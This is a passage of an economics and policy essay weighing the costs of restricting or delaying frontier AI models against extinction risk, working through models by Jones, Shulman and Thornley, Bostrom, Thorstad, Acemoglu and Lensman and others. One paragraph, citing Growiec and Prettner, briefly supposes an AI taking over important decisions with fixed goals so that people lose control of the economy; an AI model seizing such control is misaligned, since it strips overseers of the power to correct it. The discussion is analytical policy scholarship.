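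These yearly percentages seem too high for the value of life used to calculate them. At $10 million a life, removing the full half-point of risk is worth $50,000 a person, or about seven months of GDP. The baseline plan spends nineteen months of GDP over ten years to remove a third of a point. The discrepancy appears to come from a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, where ten years of spending lower the risk but the equations count only one year of lost consumption as the cost. If all ten years are counted, T drops out of the condition above, the left side falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best amount to spend at baseline is zero. Of the dozen cases Jones lists, only the one that gives some value to future people would still justify any spending, at about 5 percent of GDP a year.

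This correction doesn't change the price of $100,000 per percentage point, which comes directly from the value of a life, but it does change how effective safety spending must be. One percent of a single year's GDP is $850 a person. Spending that much pays for itself if it removes 0.0085 of a percentage point of risk, and under Jones's baseline guess it would remove less than half of that. If a modest research budget could do much better than his guess, the case for spending is still strong, even if only people alive today count.

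Jones's model covers spending on safety but not bans. It assumes that AI will be developed and that income will grow along the same path however much people spend on protection. Restricting access would change that path, because it would reduce growth and delay medicine, and it would lower the risk by a different route from research. Only the paper's estimate of the value of reducing risk therefore applies to a restriction. Its spending shares, including the 15.8 percent, don't measure how much a government should sacrifice to keep models off the market.

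### An ordinary cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley use the standard methods of US regulatory analysis and conclude that preventing catastrophes is worthwhile. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and combine Ord's estimates for the next century: 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent a decade if the danger is constant. At that rate, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

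Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of Americans, so the package would save 181,500 American lives on average. At the low value of $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and is discounted at a steep 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion. About 80 percent of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test even without counting foreigners or future generations. On the values that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, its benefits are more than 20 times its costs.

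The weak point is the 0.1 figure, which is a judgment with no data behind it. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which they call a low bar.

Much of the difference from Jones comes from how much risk they expect money to remove. In their package, removing a percentage point of risk costs at most $4 trillion. In Jones's baseline, even the first dollars spent reduce risk at a cost of about $80 trillion a point, if Americans alone pay. At $10 million a life, removing a point of extinction risk is worth about $33 trillion to Americans. The package is therefore well worth buying at $4 trillion a point but not at $80 trillion, and the value placed on a life hardly affects that conclusion. However, the two estimates are for different dangers. About $300 billion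 of the package's projected spending goes on pandemics, for things like protective equipment, prototype vaccines and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion, and the package contains no limits on who may use a model.

### Adding everyone who might live later

Extinction would also prevent everyone who could have lived afterwards from existing. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people that could be. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10 trillion possible lives. For a utilitarian who wants to maximize wellbeing and weighs future and present wellbeing equally, this looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible.

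Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, that utilitarians should accept more than 10 million years of delay in return for a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. If the future could run for a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1 percent of that, or 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in a billion.

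No government could detect an effect that small, or even tell whether it raised or lowered the risk. By Bostrom's argument, a restriction that raised the risk by one in a billion, perhaps by pushing research somewhere it is done less carefully, would be as bad as one that lowered it by the same amount would be good. The argument makes the direction of the effect matter far more than the restriction's cost, but it doesn't help determine that direction.

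It also depends on caring about possible people as well as actual ones. Bostrom considers a "person-affecting" utilitarian, who cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway and sees no loss if others are never born. On this view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person, which is terrible but comparable to the harm done by poverty and disease. If advanced technology could greatly extend life, delay is dangerous too, because people will die of old age before it arrives. This utilitarian therefore has to weigh speed against safety, while Bostrom's standard utilitarian always chooses safety.

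Shulman and Thornley worry that a government that took the standard utilitarian view might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that carry even a tiny risk. It might also cut pensions and medical care to fund sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. Very cautious regulation could deny living people cures and other goods. Most voters would reject such a program, so a democratic government could not adopt or sustain it. Shulman and Thornley conclude that longtermists, people who are especially concerned that the long-term future goes well, should ask governments only for ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

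They argue that this gives up little safety, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and each one reduces the risk that the next can remove. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen spreads beyond a thousand people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratory research that halves the first chance lowers the total by half a percentage point. If an early-warning system has already halved the second chance, the same research lowers the total by only a quarter of a point.

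The reasoning is convincing for pathogens, where several cheap and well-understood defenses exist, but less so for AI. If inexpensive safety research does not work, the measures that matter could be the ones that fail the ordinary test, and a government that relied on the test would then leave much of the danger in place.

The calculation can still count future people through what present people want for them. American agencies sometimes count what citizens would pay to honor a moral commitment. The Justice Department, for instance, counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If every American would give $5 a year for the sake of the distant future, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges for survivors of a catastrophe. People's views on extinction also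 shift easily. In one survey they cite, 23 percent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the questions drew attention to long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when respondents were also asked to assume that future life would be much better than today's.

### When caring about the future favors AI

It seems obvious that anyone who gives more weight to the future should accept less risk of extinction. Jones found in his 2023 paper that this holds only if AI leaves lifespans unchanged. He lowered the discount rate in the model that produced his risk cutoffs, for the case in which AI brings infinite consumption at once. For γ = 2 and no change in mortality, the cutoff is

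δ* = 1/7 × 1/(1 + 0.02/d).

The 0.02 is ordinary growth, and d is the effective discount rate, which is the planner's impatience plus the death rate minus the birth rate. At Jones's original d of 2 percent, the planner accepts a risk of up to 7.1 percent. At 0.55 percent the cutoff falls to 3.1 percent, and it approaches zero as d does. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on wellbeing, so AI only gets them there sooner. The more weight the planner gives to the distant future, the less getting there sooner is worth compared with surviving.

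If AI also halves mortality, the result reverses. With γ = 2, the cutoff was 30.4 percent under the original discounting, but a planner who uses the lower rate, and so gives great weight to future people, would accept a 91.2 percent chance of killing everyone. Halving the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year also lowers the effective discount rate, from 0.55 percent to 0.05 percent. This raises the value the planner places on a constant stream of wellbeing from about 180 years' worth to 2,000 years' worth.

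The 91 percent figure compares a world with AI to one in which mortality never falls, so a planner should not treat it as a guide to policy. A restriction that lasts a few years only postpones medical advances. With a discount rate of 0.05 percent, a short delay reduces the value of the whole future very little, even though the same low rate makes permanent refusal look disastrous. People who would die during the delay have a stronger complaint, as Bostrom's person-affecting utilitarian would point out.

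### If the danger never ends

Bostrom's exchange rate takes for granted that humanity will probably last a very long time if it survives the present danger. Thorstad (2023), in *High Risk, Low Reward*, argues that people who think the danger is great have little right to that assumption. The philosopher starts from a simple model, originally Ord's, in which every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

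v(1-r) + v(1-r)² + v(1-r)³ + … = v(1-r)/r.

Humanity can expect four more centuries' worth of value if r is 20 percent, and nearly a thousand centuries' worth if r is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that a policy removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival brings the value of this century and everything after it, which comes to v/r. Multiplying the two gives

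(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

Cutting this century's extinction risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. A high risk makes the same proportional cut larger in percentage points, but it also means that humanity will probably not survive long afterward.

Cutting risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less the higher you think the risk is. Taking one point off a risk of 20 percent per century is worth 0.01/0.2 of a century, or five years. Bostrom's figure for one point was 10 million years. Both calculations include future people and apply no discount for impatience. Thorstad's repeated danger acts like a discount rate, because each later century counts only if humanity has survived all the earlier ones.

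More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If each century is better than the last, so that the hundredth is worth a hundred times as much as the first, removing a tenth of this century's 20 percent risk is worth half a century instead of a tenth. If all centuries are equally valuable, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century forever is still worth only five-ninths of a century.

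Ten years of everyone's wellbeing is still an enormous benefit for a single policy. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value and therefore outweighs nearly everything else. If the objection is right, a government can't justify unlimited costs by appealing to the size of the future, and the value of a restriction is closer to what living people would pay for it.

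### A time of perils

The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has gained the power to destroy itself and has not yet learned to control that power. If it gets through, the risk falls to a low level and the long future becomes likely. Thorstad works out what this does to the value of a policy. Let the perils last N centuries, and let F be the value of the safe future that follows. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

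f × v × [1 - (1-r)^N] + f × r × (1-r)^(N-1) × F.

The first part can never exceed v. The second part holds the prize, and it shrinks quickly as N grows because humanity has to survive every perilous century to collect. With a 20 percent risk in each perilous century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth the following number of present-day centuries:

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
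|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to put everything into surviving, but the second is so unlikely to survive that they would do better to enjoy the time left.

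A reduction in risk therefore has astronomical value only if a short period of danger is followed by great and lasting safety. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect both. New technology created the danger, and future technology will be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but a more united world would not lower the risk enough. India and China each contain more than 15 percent of the world's population, so merging all countries into one would multiply the number of people their governments look after by less than seven. For the United States, with about 4 percent, the factor would be about 25, and the risk has to fall by much more than that.

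Thorstad leaves aside the argument that matters most for AI, saying only that the question is too large for one paper. A very capable system that reliably did what people wanted might manage all the other dangers, which would end the time of perils within decades. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to get such a system right, and also a reason not to delay it for long while older dangers continue.

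### Whether faster growth makes the world safer

Economists have given a more detailed reason to expect safety later. Aschenbrenner, whose paper began this line of work, argued that the world may have become advanced enough to destroy itself before it was rich enough to spend much on protection. If so, faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve humanity's chances in the long run. The later model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner separates two reasons for this, and the simpler one does not depend on economics.

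Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the yearly chance of catastrophe at that level. The total danger adds up δ over all the years. It can equally be added up over levels of technology, with each level's danger multiplied by the time that the world spends there:

total danger = ∫ δ(A) × (1/speed at A) dA.

Moving faster through a range of technologies shortens the time at risk and so lowers the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world must pass through a stage with a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. If the passage takes 100 years, the total chance of catastrophe is about 9.5 percent. At twice the speed it takes 50 years, and the chance is about 4.9 percent. Standing still would be the worst choice, because any constant yearly risk eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a world that keeps returning to 1924. Even if that year was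 safer than today, the world would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century repeatedly until one ended in catastrophe.

This reasoning works only if advanced technology eventually becomes safe. If it doesn't, catastrophe comes sooner or later, however fast or slowly technology advances. The economic part of the model gives a reason to expect safety. Better technology raises A, the most people can consume, but they can choose to consume only a share x of it and use the rest for protection. The yearly danger is proportional to A^α × x^β, where β is larger than α. Suppose α = 1 and β = 2, and A grows fourfold. If people halve x, the danger stays the same and their consumption doubles. If they cut x slightly more, the danger falls and consumption still grows.

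Rich people have good reason to make that sacrifice, since they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. The danger can therefore rise and later fall as a society grows richer, a pattern known as a Kuznets curve, which some economists have also found for pollution. Faster growth gets a society to the safe part of the curve sooner. People are also more careful today if they expect a richer future.

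Thorstad's main criticism of Aschenbrenner's original model was that it treated consumption as the source of danger, whereas AI and engineered pathogens are dangers of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their newer model withstands this criticism, and it does make the danger rise directly with technology. A harder criticism to answer is that the model's planner always buys the best amount of safety, while real governments leave much of that work to each other because every country benefits from protection that another pays for. In an online discussion of the original paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter added that fear of conquest can drive states to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently bad policy can make faster growth more dangerous.

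Their result is also about technology as a whole. It assumes that vaccines speed up along with the ability to design pathogens. In one of their own examples, only the dangerous technology moves faster, while protection improves at its old pace. The total danger then becomes infinite, and a world that might have survived no longer can. Restrictions on frontier AI slow one technology and leave most others alone, so the general case for growth counts against them only to the extent that the restricted models would have improved protection more than they added to the danger.

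So far the risk has come from living with a technology, but some of it may come from developing the next one. If each new step carries its own one-time risk, taking the steps faster changes only when those risks are faced. Stopping before the most dangerous steps would then lower the total risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same distinction to AI and points out that the value of slowing down depends on how much protection safety research can produce in the extra time, which nobody has measured.

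A planner can spend more on safety as the danger grows only while people still control the economy. Growiec and Prettner point out that the Kuznets curve assumes they do. If an AI takes over important decisions before people realize that growth is dangerous, its goals may already be fixed, and people would no longer control the wealth that was supposed to pay for safety.

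## What a restriction costs and when waiting pays

When a government withholds a model, the developer loses sales and would-be users lose the model's benefits. These two losses can differ greatly in size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm pays $100,000 a month for a model that saves it $300,000 of work. The government restricts the model, and the firm switches to a rival's, which costs $90,000 and saves $270,000. The developer loses $100,000 of monthly revenue, most of which goes to the rival. If both models cost the same to run, society loses only $30,000 a month, the difference in the work saved.

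If no other model could do the job, society would lose the $300,000 minus the cost of running the model. That loss may be far more than the developer's lost sales. The cost to society is therefore the difference in value between the withheld model and the best one available, added up over everyone who goes without it and for as long as the hold lasts.

A developer's losses still matter to everyone else if they are large enough. Anthropic has promised to spend about $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due within a year of September 30, 2026. The company must pay these bills whether or not it is allowed to sell its best model. A long hold would leave less money to train the next model, and could leave chips idle unless other companies took them over. Critics see slower training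 as a drawback of the restriction, while some supporters would welcome it.

### What the sales figures can tell us

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its run rate, an unaudited company figure that projects recent sales over a full year, was about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later.

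Revenue figures can also differ widely for the same company. On September 29, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) put a similar measure at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or $40 billion a year at that pace, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Growth during the quarter explains some of the difference between $40 billion and $50 billion, but it can't explain the $70 billion figure.

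Even an accurate revenue figure would not measure what society gains. Developing and running the models uses up real resources. OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so it spent more than twice its revenue. But users can gain a lot without paying much. About 100 million people, or 8.5 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it, and more than a billion use it for free. When OpenAI cuts its prices, its revenue per customer falls, but its customers are better off.

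The sales figures also suggest that many customers can switch. Large buyers of Anthropic's programming tool, such as Meta and Microsoft, have been pushing their staff towards tools built in-house, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), and daily use of OpenAI's competing product rose tenfold in less than three months. New models also differ greatly in how much value they add, and withholding GPT-6 would have cost much more than withholding GPT-6.2. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled in the autumn, largely because GPT-6.2 disappointed customers.

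Revenue can still give a rough idea of how much risk a restriction would have to remove. Together the two companies earned about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year. At $10 million a life, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth about $33 trillion to Americans. If a restriction wiped out benefits equal to a year of that revenue, cutting extinction risk by about 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 30,000, would offset the loss. If users gain ten times what they pay, the cut would have to be about 0.03 points. This estimate leaves out future growth that customers aren't yet paying for.

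### Writing more code and shipping a little more software

The best evidence of large gains from AI comes from programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of their AI use. They matched developers who adopted a tool with similar ones who had not, then compared the two groups' later activity. Autocomplete tools raised the number of code changes by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent.

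Much less of this reached users. MIT Sloan reported in September that developers started 50 percent more projects and put out 30 percent more releases. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total use. They attribute the gap to the work people still have to do, which is to decide what to build, check it and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so extra AI is a poor replacement for missing human work.

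To see what that number implies, take the standard formula for combining two inputs and give AI and human effort equal weight, purely for illustration:

output = (½ × AI^(-3) + ½ × human^(-3))^(-1/3).

The two inputs, AI's part and human effort, both start at 1. If AI's part rises by 180 percent and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. Doubling AI's part from there adds only about 1 percent more, and no amount of AI could raise output by more than 26 percent. A withheld model might therefore be far better at writing code than the one people already have, yet add little to the software they use.

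The study also gives a rough estimate of the effect of losing the newest tools. Developers who kept the interactive agents but lost the autonomous ones would make about 14 percent fewer code changes, and the fall in releases would presumably be smaller. These are differences between generations of tools, though, and a single new model could have a larger or smaller effect. Companies may also reorganize so that people hold up the work less, which would increase the gains. And we can't infer a model's effect on drug research from software releases.

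### How much risk a year's delay must remove

The welfare formula behind Jones's cutoffs can also measure how a delay changes welfare. The calculation below uses his assumptions but is not in his paper. It assumes that consumption grows 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it, that risk aversion γ is 2, and that adoption carries a one-time risk, set here at 1 percent, that everyone dies.

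With γ = 2, a person's utility is 7 - 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and the effective discount rate is 2 percent. The welfare from adopting AI today, per person, is

0.99 × (7/0.02 - 1/0.12) = 0.99 × 341.67 = 338.25.

Now suppose the planner waits a year and then faces a risk of δ′. The year of waiting is worth 5.95, slightly less than a full year at today's utility of 6 because of discounting. At the end of it, consumption is 2 percent higher and everything that follows is a year further off. Survival is then worth

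e^(-0.02) × (7/0.02 - e^(-0.02)/0.12) = 335.06.

The planner does equally well either way when

5.95 + (1 - δ′) × 335.06 = 338.25,

which gives δ′ = 0.825 percent. A one-year delay therefore pays if it cuts the risk from 1 percent to below 0.825 percent, a reduction of about 0.18 percentage points.

If AI would also halve mortality, the effective discount rate after adoption falls to 1.5 percent. Adopting now is worth 0.99 × (7/0.015 - 1/0.115), or 453.39, and survival after a year's wait is worth 449.07. The break-even risk is then 0.363 percent, so the delay has to remove about 0.64 points. The same steps for other values of γ give the following reductions, in percentage points:

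| γ | AI speeds up growth only | AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | More than the whole risk |
| 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

A planner with γ = 1 who expects AI to halve mortality should not wait a full year even if the wait would make AI perfectly safe. For the other planners in the table, whether to wait a year depends on the initial risk, since a delay can't remove more risk than there is. With γ = 2, a full year's delay is never worthwhile if the initial risk is below 0.19 percent, or below 0.64 percent if AI would halve mortality. Such a planner who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 should therefore oppose a year without AI, however good the safety research.

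These figures are for a case in which the world goes without all of AI's benefits for a year and all later progress comes a year late. Consumption in every later year would then be nearly 8 percent lower than without the delay. Withholding a single model takes away much less. Suppose the model accounts for a tenth of AI's benefits and the government withholds it for a month. With γ = 2, the hold is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 70,000. If AI would also halve mortality, the required reduction is about 1 in 19,000.

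The growth model's figure for a full year, 0.18 points, is more than fifty times the 0.003 points estimated from current revenue, mostly because it includes growth that has not happened yet. Someone who expects AI to remain a useful business tool should use a figure near 0.003, and someone who expects it to bring 10 percent growth should use 0.18.

### Why medicine is the best argument against delay

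The break-even calculation assumes that 1 percent of people die each year and that AI would cut that to half a percent. Each person's chance of dying in a given year is therefore half a percentage point higher without AI. Extinction would kill the same people, so a one-year delay breaks even only if it reduces the probability of extinction by about as much. If AI halved mortality but did not raise growth, the formula gives a break-even reduction of 0.49 percentage points, almost three times the reduction required if AI only raised growth.

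People still get richer if growth is delayed by a year, but someone who dies that year while waiting for a treatment never gets it. About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is about 62 million a year, so an AI that halved mortality would save about 31 million people in its first year.

But Bostrom himself thinks that AI just short of superintelligence is unlikely to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. A few weeks' delay in releasing a model that designs drugs might not change when patients get them, if the drugs would have had to wait for a trial anyway. A delay of several years probably would, because every later step would start late.

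Letting medical researchers keep using the model would avoid much of this loss, but a government would have to separate them from everyone else. That is difficult in biology because some of the knowledge that helps design a vaccine can also help design a pathogen.

### Waiting in order to learn

The break-even calculation assumes the risk is known. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a planner who doesn't know whether a new technology is dangerous and learns about it over time. The technology can be used in every sector of the economy and grows faster than the old one. It may also turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Some sectors that have adopted it by then will be unable to return to the old technology. Their example is schools, which might never be able to remove chatbots even after it became clear that students were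 learning less.

A sector should switch when this year's gain is larger than the expected loss from being trapped. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

N - O > μ × λ × η × [O/(ρ - g_O) + (D - 1) × N/(ρ - g_N)].

N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology. On the right, μ is the current belief that the disaster is real, λ is the yearly chance that it strikes if it is real, and η is the chance that the sector can't go back to the old technology. The bracket is what a sector loses if it can't go back, which is all its future output from the old technology plus any damage beyond the new technology's output. D is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, ρ is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of O and N.

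Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the planner's belief that one is coming. The sectors with the least potential for damage adopt first, and the others follow as μ falls. In the numerical example, the planner starts with a 20 percent belief that a disaster is coming. If it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back to the old one. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, full adoption takes about 40 years. The formula gives only 3 percent of sectors using it after 20 years and 29 percent after 30. Adoption starts slowly because the technology is at first barely better than the old one and the belief in a disaster is still high.

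If the technology adds 1.8 points of growth instead of 0.6, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The better technology arrives later because, in this model, a more powerful technology also does more damage, and growth keeps adding to that damage. Faster growth also moves most of the technology's value into the distant future, so a few years of delay give up a smaller share of the total. The result holds only when a disaster would destroy more than the technology produces. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth should speed up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller.

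The decades in this example are poor evidence about how long to hold back a frontier AI model. The economic model needs growth to stay below the 4 percent discount rate, so it can't represent Jones's 10 percent growth. Its planner also treats damage as lost income and has no special aversion to losing everything. The disasters Acemoglu and Lensman list are disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. Society survives all of them and can change course in the sectors that aren't trapped. Extinction would trap every sector at once, which strengthens the reason for caution, but the planner could learn only from earlier, smaller warnings.

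Their argument for treating sectors differently depends much less on these numbers. A company bears only part of the damage it may cause, so it adopts AI too early. Companies may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media platform might profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great harm to democracy, and so be among the first to adopt when it should be among the last. A uniform tax on using AI would slow every sector but leave the order unchanged. Acemoglu and Lensman show that the government can always improve on an unregulated market with a "regulatory sandbox", in which the less dangerous sectors choose freely and the others must wait until a set date.

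For frontier models, a rule of this kind would leave most customers unaffected and hold back uses such as running a power grid. Most of the benefits would continue, so the economic loss would be far smaller than under a general hold. The government would need to know roughly which uses are most dangerous and be able to stop customers in permitted sectors from using the model for something else.

### A pause for safety work

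A pause can also give researchers time to make a system safer. Houlden added this possibility to Jones's simpler model. In one test, AI brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent chance of extinction in each year of use. A six-month pause lowers that yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, and the economy grows by 2 percent a year during the pause.

In most of the cases Houlden tried, the pause lowered welfare. It raised welfare only when γ was relatively low and either the discount rate was also low or the pause removed the full tenth of the risk. The largest gain was 3.27 percent of the value of the future, while losses were around 0.4 percent. A pause helps most when γ is low, although the break-even table shows that delay also loses the most value then. This is because the risk in Houlden's model recurs every year. A planner with a low γ wants to run the AI for decades, so a slightly lower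 yearly risk adds up to a large reduction, while a more cautious planner switches it off after a few years and benefits less from the reduction.

Houlden also let the planner choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. In one case a five-year pause lowered the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and in another a 13-year pause lowered it to 0.27 percent. In many other cases the best choice was not to pause. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction explaining that the code had sometimes chosen a pause that was better than slightly longer or shorter ones but not the best overall. With the code corrected, a pause is worthwhile in cases that the correction names. Houlden left the original table in place, and it probably makes pausing look worse than it is.

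All of these calculations assume the fall in risk. Houlden notes that pausing alone is unlikely to make AI safer, and that somebody has to invest in safety research during the pause.

### Bostrom on the best time to launch

Bostrom's 2003 essay said utilitarians should accept millions of years of delay for a small gain in safety. The 2026 paper is about what is best for people alive now, and it mostly recommends short delays. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

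People today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom makes the very optimistic assumption that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 - x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, x would have to be below 33 percent.

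These limits compare launching now with never launching. If safety research lowers the risk over time, people have to weigh a safer launch against the chance of dying before it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for a range of cases. The figures below assume that life after the launch is twice as good as life now, that people discount the future at 3 percent a year, and that each extra year of life is worth slightly less than the one before:

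| Share of risk removed each year | 1% initial risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
| 10% | No delay | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | No delay | 4.4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | No delay | 7.2 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

Long delays are best when the risk is high and safety work makes moderate or slow progress. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little unless the risk is extremely high.

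The break-even arithmetic gives similar results for small risks, although it is based on much smaller medical gains. With γ = 2 and mortality halved, a full year's delay is worthwhile to a planner facing a 1 percent risk only if safety work removes at least 64 percent of that risk during the year. At a 5 percent risk, removing 11 percent is enough.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system, because they can then test it and perhaps use it in the research. In the main scenarios, risk falls by about 30 percent in the first 3.6 months (a rate of 70 percent a year), by 25 percent over the next year, and more slowly after that. If such a system is five years away and its risk today is 20 percent, the best pause after it is built lasts about nine months. Bostrom advises developing the system quickly and waiting before releasing it widely.

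Restricting access fits this advice better than limiting training, because the developer can finish and study a model while most people can't use it. But Bostrom is considering the launch of superintelligence, and the models that the US government restricted in 2026 were much weaker. Holding back each new model for months would repeatedly delay ordinary benefits, and in most cases there would be far less danger to remove.

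The medical assumption can also count in favor of waiting. If people expected research without superintelligence to slow aging by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom says, waiting 50 years for a safer launch would mean about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does today. He doesn't estimate how likely such progress is. If existing models and specialized tools can bring large advances in medicine, the case for hurrying is a good deal weaker than it appears from the 97 percent figure.

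People also differ in how long they should want to wait. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time, so Bostrom argues that a government that prioritizes the worst-off should prefer an earlier launch. Olle Häggström's reply, *full speed ahead*, calls the position of Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, Häggström worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's calculation would favor an earlier launch for him than for a younger person, but only if he survives the launch, which he doubts.

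*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, who would favor a longer delay by the reasoning in Bostrom's earlier essay. In a reply to readers, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. Damon Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the one-time danger of launching advanced AI against the dangers humanity faces while it waits. It finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. A company head or president with that priority would release a system earlier than is in the public interest.

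### What can anyone learn from a model that nobody uses?

Critics of delay argue that people learn what a technology does by using it, so holding it back only postpones the learning. This is a serious objection to Acemoglu and Lensman's model, in which the planner learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They defend this as a simplification, since people can often recognize possible misuses before a technology spreads widely. They also concede that early use might teach society about the dangers, which would be a reason to try the technology in a few sectors first.

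By their own numbers, a planner learns little from waiting passively for a short period, so the fact that nothing bad happened during a hold of a few weeks can't justify the hold. A planner who starts with a 20 percent belief in a disaster lowers it to 19.9 percent after a quiet month and 19.2 percent after a quiet year. If warning signs appear only in proportion to use, and the restriction cuts use to a tenth, the belief is still 19.9 percent after a quiet year.

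A restriction could make a model safer by allowing time for deliberate testing. The developer, officials, outside testers and selected customers can still use the model and look for ways around its safeguards. The developer can then fix the weaknesses they find before millions of people have access. The early safety gains Bostrom describes come from this kind of work and don't require the model to be on sale.

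Testers will miss some harms, because the public tries far more requests than any testing team can, and because some harms, such as a slow decline in what students learn, appear only when many people use a model for a long time. For these harms, a gradual release would probably reveal more than withholding the model entirely. In a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, the Toronto economist Joshua Gans finds that making companies liable for damage after the fact works better in many situations than restricting them beforehand. Liability lets people use the technology while they learn about it, and still gives companies a reason to be careful. It can't deal with extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, or with damage too large for the company to pay for.

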